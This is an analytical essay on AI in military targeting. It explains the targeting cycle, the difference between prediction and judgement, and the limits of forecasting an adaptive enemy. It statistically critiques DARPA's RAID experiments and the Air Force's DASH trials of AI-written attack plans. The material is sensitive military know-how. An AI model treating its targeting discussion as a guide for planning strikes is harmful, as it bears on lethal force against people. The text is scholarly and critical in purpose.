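# Human and algorithmic judgement in military targeting

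## Targeting, prediction and the claim that machines do it better

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, matching a weapon or other means to it, and checking afterwards whether the attack achieved what the commander wanted. Computers have helped with parts of this for decades. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an analysis from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes AI tools as fully integrated into current armed conflicts, mainly before anyone fires. Some of these tools sort images and others save clerical work. The most ambitious tools forecast what the enemy will do next, and their advocates hope they will do so better than a human commander and staff.

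A strike depends on several decisions, and predicting the enemy's next move helps with only some of them. Even if machines predict better than people, that would not show that they are better at targeting as a whole.

### One strike, start to finish

Suppose that Blue (the friendly side in military exercises) expects Red, the enemy, to attack across a river, and Blue's commander wants to delay the attack by a week. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine on targeting, divides the process into a cycle of six phases. In the first, the commander states the aim, the priorities and who may approve which targets. In the second, the staff study Red's force as a system and look for the part whose loss would most disrupt the crossing. They choose the fuel supply, and pick as the target a warehouse at the edge of a town where tanker trucks fill up. In the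 third, specialists work out which weapons would destroy the warehouse and estimate the civilian harm from each. In the fourth, the commander approves the target and the staff assign aircraft to it. The fifth is the mission. In the sixth, Blue assesses whether the fuel burned, whether the crossing was delayed and whether another strike is needed.

Little of this happens in strict order. If a drone crew sees the tankers leaving an hour before the attack, the warehouse becomes a poor target and the tankers on the road a better one. Blue's staff then go through a faster loop inside the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They detect the tankers, establish what and where they are, keep them in view, choose a weapon and get approval, strike, and look at the result. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the strike on the warehouse counts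 as deliberate targeting and the strike on the road as dynamic targeting. The difference is how much time the staff have, and a moving target can fall under either heading.

Software can be used at six points in this strike. One is drafting a course of action, a proposed plan for which forces do what, where and when.

| Point in the strike | Blue's question | What software can contribute |
|---|---|---|
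| Finding | Is anything of military interest near the town? | Filters hours of drone video and flags vehicles |
| Identifying | Are these fuel tankers, and are they Red's? | Classifies the vehicles, with a degree of confidence |
| Forecasting | Which road will they take, and how will Red respond to losing them? | Estimates probabilities from past movements, terrain and time of day |
| Proposing a plan | Which aircraft, which bomb, what time? | Lists or ranks courses of action |
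| Approving | Is the strike lawful, and is it worth it? | Supplies estimates, such as likely civilian casualties, to whoever decides |
| Firing | Release now? | Guides the weapon or, in some weapons, selects the target and strikes it |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff write in their doctrine that the decision to approve a strike that may kill or injure civilians will not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process".

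Success at one of these points is no evidence of success at the next. Software may recognise the tankers correctly but predict the wrong road. It may get both right but propose a plan that needs aircraft Blue does not have. Even if it gets all three right, someone still has to decide whether Blue should burn a fuel convoy as it passes a school.

Forecasting is part of more of the cycle than the single row given to it. The U.S. Air Force calls targeting "inherently estimative and anticipatory", and even the slow, deliberate strike on the warehouse makes sense only if Red cannot replace the fuel within the week.

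### Advice and autonomous fire

A decision-support system is software that gives a human predictions, target recommendations or plans, and leaves the decision to that human. Blanchard and Bruun's study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), divides the functions of these systems into describing, predicting and recommending. One product may only flag vehicles, while another both forecasts troop movements and nominates targets.

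An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It finds, identifies and fires on them in a single sequence during the mission phase. It need not contain any AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) includes landmines in this category, and Sari (2026) gives the example of Phalanx, a ship's gun system that has searched for, tracked and fired on targets without operator input since 1980. Most such weapons today attack targets such as missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, according to the ICRC, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene.

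An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a tanker attacks the bus unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nothing happens until a person believes it and acts on it. How well that person catches errors depends on time, training and temperament as well as on the software.

A single machine can fall into either category, depending on how its crew uses it. In the manual mode of the American Patriot missile system, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target by itself.

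### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, split any decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information, so it includes identifying a truck in a blurred image as well as forecasting which road the truck will take tomorrow. Judgement means deciding which outcomes matter and how much.

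A small calculation shows why predicting outcomes is separate from judging how much they matter. A forecast gives Blue's aircraft an 80% chance of reaching the tankers, which would delay Red's attack, and a 20% chance of being shot down. The delay is given a value of 1. A commander who gives the loss of aircraft and crew a weight of 3 sends the mission, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one who gives it a weight of 5 does not, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Both accept the same forecast. A more accurate forecast might change either decision, but it could not settle which commander has the weight right.

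Goldfarb and Lindsay draw an economic argument from this. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, because the two go together. Similarly, they argue, machine learning makes prediction easier, so armed forces will make many more predictions. Each one needs a person to judge what is at stake, so human judgement becomes more valuable. They expect machines to take over where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and people to keep the advantage where data are sparse and goals contested, as in strategy and command. Intelligence and planning need both, they say, because data are plentiful but the judgements are hard. They call the combination of a clear goal and poor data risky, and give targeting error as an example. They restated the argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), again concluding that AI makes people more important in war.

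One objection is that judgement may itself be automated. Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that where a commander can state in advance exactly which conditions call for which action, one judgement can govern any number of cases. Blue's commander could decide once to "strike any fuel tanker on the north road after dark", and a machine could apply that judgement a hundred times. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* presents an economic model in which better prediction does not always make judgement more important in complex environments. The effect depends a great deal on whether the better prediction allows automated decisions.

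The objection can go further. Software trained on a commander's past approvals could forecast what that commander would approve next, which would make judgement one more thing to predict. The output of some tools is already close to a verdict. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a target. Any preference for one munition over another involves some weighting of harm to bystanders against military results, even if nobody has written it down.

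Goldfarb and Lindsay's best reply is that such weightings come from people and past cases, and that war keeps producing cases nobody foresaw. This is persuasive for the opening week of a war, but much less so for a decision about the fiftieth tanker of the month. Their thesis depends partly on how often unforeseen cases arise, which will vary by task. Brenner (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that AI will improve short-term political forecasting, but that leaders cannot rely on it for judgement and it will not end strategic surprise.

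### Why an enemy is harder to forecast than the weather

An enemy is harder to predict than the weather because an enemy can react to the prediction. An enemy who learns what the other side predicts, or guesses it from where that side puts its guns, has every reason to make it wrong. Meteorologists can also check their forecasts every day, whereas wars are rare and seldom alike. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, write that problems with an antagonist are tremendously more complex than problems without one. They divide the task into recognising the enemy's intent, seeing through concealment and deception, and forming a plan that allows for countermoves. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that once AI gets good at solving a given problem, a savvy adversary "will attempt to change the problem".

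This worry is older than machine learning. Lindsay's later article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* discusses David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile-defence project. Parnas objected that fire-control software has to contain assumptions about enemy weapons, that the enemy could change some of those weapons' characteristics on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before then.

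An example with two routes makes the difficulty exact. Red can attack by route A or route B, and took A in 70 of its last 100 attacks. Blue's software learns this and predicts A every time. If Red carries on as before, the forecast is right 70% of the time, and no predictor with only those frequencies to go on could do better. (Predicting A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time would be worse: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.)

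Then Red notices that Blue's guns are always waiting on A, and switches every attack to B. Accuracy drops from 70% to zero. If the software keeps counting every attack, the tally for B has to rise from 30 to 70 just to draw level with A, which means forty wrong forecasts in a row. Software that follows the majority of the last five attacks adapts faster, switching its forecast to B after at most three wrong forecasts. But a Red commander who works out that rule can beat it by repeating a cycle of three attacks on A and three on B. Each time the five-attack majority shifts to one route, Red switches to the other, so every forecast is wrong once the cycle is under way.

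A better program would spot so regular a cycle. Red's answer is to have no pattern, and to toss a fair coin before each attack. Let q be the probability that Blue predicts A, however Blue arrives at its prediction. The forecast is right when Blue predicts A and the coin gives A, or when Blue predicts B and the coin gives B:

P(correct) = q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½

The result does not depend on q. Against an opponent who chooses between two options evenly at random, no predictor is right more than 50% of the time on average, whatever its data or computing power. The same limit applies to a general with thirty years of experience. The limit holds only while Blue has no information about how the coin fell, so Blue can do better if, for example, a drone sees Red's column turning towards B.

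Few enemies act at random. Kott and Ownby list terrain, weather, supplies, doctrine, training and cultural habit among the things that shape what an enemy does. Forecasters can use these regularities, and some hold even if the enemy knows about the forecasting software. A bridge too weak for tanks, for example, stays too weak. Experiments are needed to show how much these regularities help against an enemy who is trying to hide them.

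### The claim and three ways to measure it

The claim to be tested is that software predicts an adversary's actions better than human commanders and their staffs do with the same information. "Better" may mean that its forecasts are more accurate, that they improve the outcome more, or that they are more reliable against an adaptive adversary, one that changes its behaviour when it learns how friendly forces predict it.

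Accuracy is the easiest aspect of prediction to measure, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose Red can send 300 soldiers across the river by route A or 200 by route B, but none by whichever route Blue guards. Red's best policy is to take A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. (If Red chose each route half the time, Blue could guard A and hold the average to 100.) If Blue always predicts B and guards it, Blue is right 60% of the time and lets through an average of 0.4 × 300 = 120 soldiers. If Blue always predicts A and guards it, Blue is right only 40% of the time but lets through the same average, 0.6 × 200 = 120.

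Robustness takes longer to test because Red needs several rounds, some knowledge of how Blue behaves and a reason to exploit it. Software may win its first encounter because the opponent does not yet know what to look for.

Some comparisons that seem to bear on the claim use none of these measures. Kott and Ownby describe a blind test of CADET, a tool that expanded an officer's outline of a brigade attack into a detailed plan with expected enemy reactions. Nine American field-grade officers graded plans for five scenarios without knowing which came from CADET and which from human staffs. CADET averaged 4.2 and the humans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. A plan took about 0.4 person-hours with CADET and 16 without it, with no loss of quality that the nine judges could detect. The judges also had the impression that the plans anticipated enemy moves well ahead. Kott and Ownby call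 that "largely an illusion", because CADET worked backwards from key events that a human had already laid down and could not look ahead. No enemy fought against the plans, so the test measured how they looked to experienced readers, not how well they anticipated an enemy.

Even when a forecast does well on all three measures, a person still has to decide whether to rely on it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studies two opposite errors in that decision. Automation bias is following a machine's advice even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice because it comes from a machine, even when it is the better guide.

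The law of war also imposes duties that a forecast cannot fulfil. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require them to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. Some of these precautions bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC takes to mean human beings. Even if the software is right about the tankers and the road, Blue's commander still has to consider whether civilians are on the road too.

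## DARPA's RAID experiments: software against a human staff, 2004–2008

The most direct test of whether software predicts an enemy better than a human staff was a set of simulated street battles. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged them for its Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme, which ran from 2004 to 2008. DARPA wanted software that could anticipate the enemy's responses, which CADET could not do, and that was fast enough for a company commander to use during a fight. DARPA tested the software by having commanders fight the same battle twice, once with RAID and once with four experienced people doing its job.

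### How RAID made a forecast

RAID forecast movement with Linguistic Geometry, a method for working out moves and countermoves. Boris Stilman, the computer scientist who invented it, told his university's newsletter, UCD Engineering News, that the work began in Moscow in 1972, on a project to describe mathematically how advanced chess players think.

A simple chess program tries a move, then each possible reply, then each answer to that reply. A street battle has too many combinations for this. The first RAID games had 43 units across the two sides. If each had only five options, a single round of simultaneous moves would allow 5^43 combinations, or about 10^30. Ownby and Kott (2006), in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*, put the complexity of the whole problem at 10^10,700.

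Linguistic Geometry avoids most of this by building plans in pieces. *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) describes the steps. Suppose Blue wants a team to reach a government building. The algorithm lays out several sequences of actions that would get the team there, the moves Red could make to stop it, and Blue's responses. It groups these sequences into clusters and repeats the process for the remaining units and goals. It then searches for the best moves among the clusters, which are far fewer than the possible positions on the map. In *Linguistic Geometry*, Stilman, Yakhnis and Umanskiy (2010) call the building blocks "zones" and write that the method constructs strategies for every side in the conflict. RAID could not work out one side's actions without assuming the other's, so a forecast of Red's moves always came with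 recommended moves for Blue.

Reasoning of this kind finds what a capable Red ought to do. Frightened or stubborn fighters may do something else, so RAID also had a model of the enemy's state of mind. This was a Bayesian belief network, a web of probabilities linking actions to emotions and goals, in which each observation changes the estimates of everything connected to it. Some invented numbers show the principle. Say that 20% of Red's teams are demoralised, that a demoralised team halts under fire 80% of the time, and that other teams halt 30% of the time. When a team halts, the probability that it is demoralised rises from 20% to 40%:

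0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4

If the team halts again in a separate exchange of fire, the same calculation starting from 40% gives 64%. RAID then simulated many copies of the team, called "ghosts", forward in time to see what a team in that frame of mind might do.

Another module looked for deception. It weighed what Blue could observe against the resources a trick would take and what Red would gain if Blue fell for it. A feint is more likely if it takes few resources and would draw Blue away from its objective.

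RAID showed the commander an animated map, with red lines for predicted enemy movements, blue lines for recommended friendly ones, and marks where firefights were likely. A new forecast took two minutes on average and five at most.

### The same battle, fought twice

The Phase I experiments ran on an Army combat simulator in 2005. Blue had five Stryker armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers. Red had 20 teams of three insurgents with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades, who moved slightly faster because they were assumed to know the streets. Each game covered about a square kilometre of a city and lasted around two hours. Blue had to seize a place, defend one, or withdraw to a rallying point, in scenarios that drew on the fighting in Mogadishu, Najaf and Fallujah.

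Five experienced wargamers played Red and could use any tactics they liked. The same officer commanded Blue in both games of a pair, several days apart, with the RAID game sometimes first and sometimes second. In the game without RAID, two operations experts and two intelligence experts gave the commander the same kinds of forecasts and advice that RAID gave in the other. The organisers discarded a few pairs in which something had spoiled the comparison.

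Red's players did not know whether they were facing RAID or the staff. According to Stilman, DARPA asked the Red commander after each fight which it had been, and the commander was wrong 44% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The experiments were carefully designed and set a high benchmark by comparing RAID with a dedicated human staff. Ownby and Kott note that a company commander would not normally have such a staff during a battle. In practice, the commander would choose between RAID and no help at all, but the experiments did not include an unaided commander.

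### Eleven wins in eighteen

Ownby and Kott report that the commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs. The score combined progress towards the objective, enemy dead, friendly losses and harm to civilians, and the organisers adjusted the weights for each type of mission. In the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

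Winning 11 of 18 pairs is weak evidence that RAID was better than the staff. If each side were equally likely to win any pair, RAID would still win 11 or more with a probability of about 0.24. It would have needed 13 wins to bring that probability below the customary threshold of 0.05. If RAID's true win rate was 61%, the rate it achieved here, DARPA would have needed about 120 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that it was better than the staff.

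The size of the wins does not help much either. Kott and Ownby's slides give all nine pairs of scores from the first experiment:

| Pair | With RAID | With staff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.91 | 69.76 | +2.15 |
| 2 | 78.34 | 75.07 | +3.27 |
| 3 | 84.66 | 86.81 | −2.15 |
| 4 | 74.22 | 78.11 | −3.89 |
| 5 | 83.04 | 73.35 | +9.69 |
| 6 | 80.25 | 81.41 | −1.16 |
| 7 | 94.83 | 82.93 | +11.90 |
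| 8 | 89.31 | 85.92 | +3.39 |
| 9 | 81.09 | 79.30 | +1.79 |

RAID led by an average of 2.8 points across the nine pairs, but by only half a point when pairs 5 and 7 are excluded. The slides give a significance of 92.6% for this experiment, and Ownby and Kott give 81% for the next one, both below the 95% that researchers usually ask for.

DARPA's goal for Phase I was only that a commander with RAID should score as high as one with a larger staff, and the average scores met that goal. Eighteen pairs are too few to rule out a small advantage for the staff, but they make it unlikely that RAID was much worse than the four people it replaced.

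RAID's clearest advantage was in forecasting where Red's teams would go. On average, the staff's predicted locations were about twice as far off as RAID's. In some games, RAID's forecasts were accurate to within one building for 19 of the 20 Red teams.

The other results are harder to interpret. Ownby and Kott had some Red players act out emotions assigned to their teams. RAID and the staff identified largely the same demoralised teams, but RAID did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game, it flagged a "cowardly" team on Blue's flank. The commander continued without reinforcing that side, and no attack came. However, the players were acting out fear through the movements of simulated soldiers, and a program may detect this more easily than real fear.

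Red attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the staff three, so both missed more than half, and Ownby and Kott accept that a difference of one means little. The paper does not give a count of false alarms, which makes even RAID's four successes hard to judge, because a program that called every movement a feint would have caught all nine.

Phase I also suited software in several ways. Both sides knew the location, strength and movement of every unit on the map, "much like a chess game" in Ownby and Kott's words, so much of the work was tracking twenty enemy teams at once. Staff and players said in exit interviews that RAID did not forget or overlook any of them. The forecasts reached only 30 minutes ahead. RAID's developers had also used the same simulator to study both sides' tactics, so some of what they learned may have applied only to the simulator, not to street fighting.

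The battle scores also measure RAID's forecasts and plans together, so they cannot isolate the value of prediction. To make the games represent RAID's advice, the organisers required Blue's commanders to follow its general recommendations and deviate only as needed to carry them out. The commanders credited both the forecasts and the plans, saying that the forecasts were more accurate and that the detailed plans made them pay more attention to timing. The rule also differed from the intended use, since Kott and Ownby had described a product that an officer could consult occasionally or ignore entirely.

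Keeping Red unaware of RAID also had a drawback, because players who do not know they are fighting a program cannot study its habits and exploit them, as an adaptive adversary would. The Phase I games therefore tested RAID against inventive opponents, but not against opponents who were trying to beat the software itself. Kott and Ownby had foreseen the danger of such exploitation, and their research agenda includes the problem of how to stop Red from using Blue's pattern-recognition software to deceive Blue.

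### Where the hidden enemies were

In later games, Blue no longer had complete information. It began with the positions of only about 20–25% of Red's force and had to infer the rest from sightings and gunfire. Kott and Milks (2016) explain in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* how they compared RAID with the staff under these conditions.

They argue that the raw size of an error says little about the software, because it depends on how well Red hides and how much Blue's soldiers happen to see. An error of 80 metres might be poor in an open square and excellent in a maze of alleys. So they take human experts as the standard, much as an engineer checks a new instrument against a trusted one. RAID passes if its error is smaller than the staff's with a high enough probability:

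P(RAID's error < staff's error) > ϑ

where ϑ is the lowest probability that the testers will accept.

Kott and Milks measured the error by adapting "circular error probable" from gunnery, where it means the radius of the circle, centred on the aiming point, into which half of a weapon's shots fall. They drew circles around all the places where RAID or the staff had placed Red's units, and widened them until they enclosed half of the units' actual positions. The radius of the circles was then the error of the whole estimate, in metres.

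Suppose there are ten Red teams, and the distances from each to the nearest guess are 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 150, 200, 300, 400 and 500 metres. The error is 60 metres, because half the teams are within that distance of a guess. The other five could be anywhere beyond 60 metres without changing the result. If the rule required 60% of the teams instead of half, the error would jump to 150 metres. Kott and Milks admit this weakness and say that moving to 60% could lead to significantly different conclusions. As they describe it, the measure also has no penalty for extra guesses, so marking more positions on the map can lower the error but never raise it.

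On this measure, 60% of RAID's estimates had an error of 76 metres or less, while 60% of the staff's had an error of 115 metres or less. RAID's error was 50 metres or less in 33.9% of its estimates, against 9.6% for the staff. RAID achieved this large advantage with most of the enemy out of sight, which answers part of the complaint about Phase I.

Some of the gap may come from the way the games were run and recorded. RAID and the staff worked on different battles, which experts had sorted into two roughly comparable groups, so the comparison is less well controlled than Phase I's, which used matched pairs. RAID's estimates went into the log automatically every minute. The staff produced a new estimate about every 15 minutes and needed time to enter it in a data-collection tool. The staff's error was 39 metres larger than RAID's (115 against 76), a distance a fighter walking at ordinary speed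 covers in about half a minute. If Red's teams were moving, a short delay in recording could account for a good part of that difference.

These figures also cover only where hidden enemies were at the time, not what they did next. The published measurements of RAID's forecasts come only from games in which nothing was hidden. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) write in *Kinetic and Cyber* that RAID's error was significantly lower on average for the enemy's intent as well as its situation, but they give no figures.

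In the experiments, Blue's commanders tended to score better in the battle when their picture of Red was more accurate. This supports the idea that better estimates are useful, although an easy battle could improve both the estimate and the score.

### Why the staff did worse

RAID had the same information as the staff and none of their experience, so the staff must not have used everything in the reports they received. Kott and colleagues attribute this mainly to cognitive bias. The staff would settle on a pattern they had learned from doctrine or earlier fights, interpret Red's behaviour through it, and discount evidence that did not fit. This often produced gross errors against a Red team that kept inventing new tactics.

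A parallel DARPA programme on command in information-rich units found something similar, though it did not test commanders against software. Kott and colleagues report that commanders there correctly assessed the information in front of them only about 60% of the time. Good displays may have made this worse by making them feel they could see everything.

In RAID, the more often staff members collaborated, the less accurate their picture of the enemy was. Kott and colleagues suggest that discussion used up attention the staff needed for the battle. It is equally possible that confusing battles caused both the inaccuracy and the extra discussion. In one experiment of the parallel programme, they counted seven episodes of collaboration, of which three improved the commander's understanding, two distracted the commander from something more important, and two reinforced a mistake.

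The diagnosis rests on what observers saw, and Kott and colleagues do not say how many errors came from bias. The Phase I exit interviews suggest a simpler cause, that people lose track of things and RAID did not. The distinction matters for improving a human staff, because a better map display might cure forgetfulness but would do little for officers who see contrary evidence and dismiss it.

A small test at the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2020 concerned a related failing, overconfidence. According to Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area*, four analysts and a machine-learning system first agreed, with all the data available, that a particular ship was in American waters. The testers then removed the feed from the Automatic Identification System, which tracks ships worldwide, leaving mostly social media and other open sources. Terry Busch, a technical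 director at the agency, said the machine lowered its confidence more than the analysts did.

Busch's account is preliminary and includes no figures, and a single ship cannot show whose confidence was better judged. The ship apparently was in American waters, so if an analyst put the probability of that at 90% and the machine put it at 70%, the analyst was closer to the truth. A common scoring method squares the distance from the right answer, giving the analyst an error of 0.01 and the machine 0.09. The machine's caution would count in its favour only if, over many ships, statements made with 90% confidence were right much less than 90% of the time. The analysts may also have remembered the answer from the first round.

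Busch partly credited the people who did the machine learning for this caution. He also warned that the agency had seen "confirmation bias in big data", with a machine that retrained itself into error. Software that learns from its own earlier conclusions can become as fixed in a pattern as the RAID staff were.

### What became of RAID

The Army took an interest in RAID before the programme ended. In November 2007, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Stilman to apply DARPA RAID technology to Army FBCB2 battle-management program* reported that Stilman's company had won a two-year contract to connect RAID to FBCB2, the system Army units used to share positions and enemy sightings. The software was to show several possible "future tracks" for the enemy, along with likely sites for ambushes and roadside bombs. Kott and Milks describe exercises with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth,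 New Jersey, in which a company commander used RAID on the move.

By 2014 a version called LG-RAID was running in command posts and vehicles and sending its forecasts to handheld devices. *Embedded Simulation to Prevent Tactical Surprise and Improve Soldier Performance* (Stevens, Eifert and colleagues, 2015) describes four exercises with it at Fort Dix, New Jersey. A leader's device gave a warning when soldiers came near a place where the software predicted the enemy would be. The software did not crash, but soldiers who went deeper into the woods lost radio contact with the commander's vehicle, and their devices fell back on the last forecast received, however old it was.

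Stevens and colleagues, who include Stilman and another of the software's developers, conclude from a questionnaire answered by 11 soldiers that soldiers rated LG-RAID as reducing the likelihood of surprise. The rating for "prevention of tactical surprise" was 4.27 out of 5, but it came from a question about whether the location of the estimated threat was "easy to understand". A soldier could rate the map highly for clarity even if the predicted locations were wrong. The paper does not compare the warnings with where the opposing force actually was, which the DARPA experiments routinely did.

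Stilman later told UCD Engineering News that the Army was adopting the software "little by little", and that commanders with RAID had outperformed those with human staffs in all six experiments. He must have meant on average, since RAID did not come out ahead in seven of the eighteen Phase I pairs.

The technology has since moved towards planning and wargaming. Inknowvation's *RAID Technology Innovative Research, Predictive and Causal Modeling for NAVSEA* lists a Navy contract from 2017 to 2020 to use LG-RAID in planning missions and matching weapons to targets. In June 2021 the Marine Corps chose the contractor BAE Systems to continue work on a new wargaming centre in Virginia, according to Defense Mirror's *U.S.M.C. Selects BAE Systems’ Wargaming and Analysis Center Prototype* (2021). BAE Systems' announcement, *BAE System's prototype selected for U.S. Marine Corps Wargaming and Analysis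 Center*, names LG-RAID as part of the prototype. In November 2025 the Marine Corps asked industry for other wargaming software that might meet its needs, and by the end of January 2026 it had 49 responses to evaluate.

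## The US Air Force's DASH experiments: attack plans by software and by officers

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force had its battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, write attack plans in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the third experiment, 97% of the best program's plans passed the Air Force's check, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. That gap is far wider than any in RAID, but it measures success at writing a workable plan, which is a narrower task than fighting a live enemy, as RAID's commanders did.

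### What the crews had to produce

DASH takes its tasks from an Air Force scheme that divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each 2025 experiment covered one kind of decision. In April, crews decided what in the battlespace they could act on and how. In July they chose weapons for targets, and in September they built whole operations around weapons already chosen.

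The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) defines that last task. The planner starts with a weapon matched to a target, works out what else the attack needs, and sets out what everyone involved will do, including where they go afterwards. For a bomber attack on Red's fuel warehouse, the planner might add an aircraft to refuel the bomber, another to jam Red's radar, a route, a timetable and a place to land. A plan can include several routes, with the usefulness, cost and risk of each.

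Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* mentions problems other than attacks: rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

The Air Force reported what share of the plans were "viable and tactically valid", but its own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, defines neither term. Presumably, a viable plan is one the available forces could carry out, with enough fuel, time and aircraft, and a tactically valid plan uses those forces as a competent officer would. In a 2024 notice for an earlier event on the same task, the laboratory promised to judge software on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Henley does not say who graded the DASH plans or whether the graders, unlike the officers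 who graded CADET's plans, knew which ones came from software.

### DASH-2: ten options in eight seconds

Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write software for the July 2025 experiment, DASH-2. Major General Robert Claude later told reporters that human staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI tools produced 400 times as many courses of action per second.

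The "courses of action" were closer to shortlists of weapons than to full plans, because the task, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was to find the best available weapon for each target. The official figures for speed vary. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, put the gain in speed at sixteen-fold, with thirty times as many solutions. Neither officer explained what the timing covered.

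Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to read the options for a single problem. The software therefore ranked the options, and the quality of the top few matters much more than the average quality.

Ohlund said the software made errors at about the same rate as people. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and he estimated that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. Claude was more guarded and said the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Their errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the kind of sensor needed in particular weather.

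Both officers can be right, since people make mistakes too. Even if the error rates are equal, the two sets of plans are not equally safe to use, because a crew that receives ten plans in the time it used to spend on three has less time to check each one. Noticing an unsuitable sensor also takes expertise.

In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts DASH, said that some tools gave inaccurate answers because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. A human planner would have considered the weather without prompting. Weather data is easy to add, but the next omission may be something else that nobody thought to list. DASH-3 only partly retested how the tools handled weather, because the simulation could not fully include it and staff announced airfield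 closures and delays by hand.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

American, Canadian and British personnel took part in DASH-3 in September 2025. Henley reports that they typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

Luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Henley doesn't give the number of plans, but if each percentage is simply the share of plans that were valid, 97% requires at least 29 plans and 48% at least 21. Even with 28 valid plans out of 29 for the software and 10 out of 21 for the people, chance would produce a gap this wide in the software's favour less than once in 10,000 experiments. The true odds are less extreme, because one program's plans for the same problem tend to resemble each other. It is much less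 clear that people and software faced the same test, and Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution.

The problems were also unfamiliar. Participants had an hour to solve problems that combined air operations with other domains such as space, cyber and the sea, though most had trained only for air operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Inexperience cannot explain everything, since Ohlund also said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the group included senior people. But the gap in training is real. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he did not have the training to make full use of other services' systems. The 48% may therefore be a fair estimate of how well today's crews would plan with ships and satellites,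 but it is a poor guide to how well they would plan an ordinary air strike.

The organisers also deliberately put the participants under stress, which did not affect the software. This is a weak objection to the result, because planners would be under stress in war too.

The data are a more serious problem. The Air Force classifies its weapons' real performance figures, and clearing new software to use them can take months, so DASH used unclassified approximations. The participants had to set aside the networks and numbers they normally worked with, a disadvantage the software did not have. A test with real data would give people back some of their advantage.

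Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, from the commander's aims to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The humans often forgot or misremembered details under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said, and RAID's players had said something similar in their exit interviews. But the company whose tool scored 97% had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. People did this work, and the software's time of less than a minute doesn't include it. If the organisers had given the crews an equally tidy reference sheet, the results would have shown how much of the gap came from planning rather than from good notes. In a real battle the information keeps changing, so someone would have to keep preparing it for the software.

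The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the human crews as a group. Henley gives neither the average score of the tools nor the score of the best human crew. Choosing the winner after the scores are known exaggerates its quality. If six equally good tools each produced valid plans 80% of the time and each wrote 30 plans, their scores would differ by luck, and the highest would average about 89%. The tool that won DASH-3 was probably better than its rivals, given the work its developers had put in, but measuring by how much would require testing them on a new set of problems.

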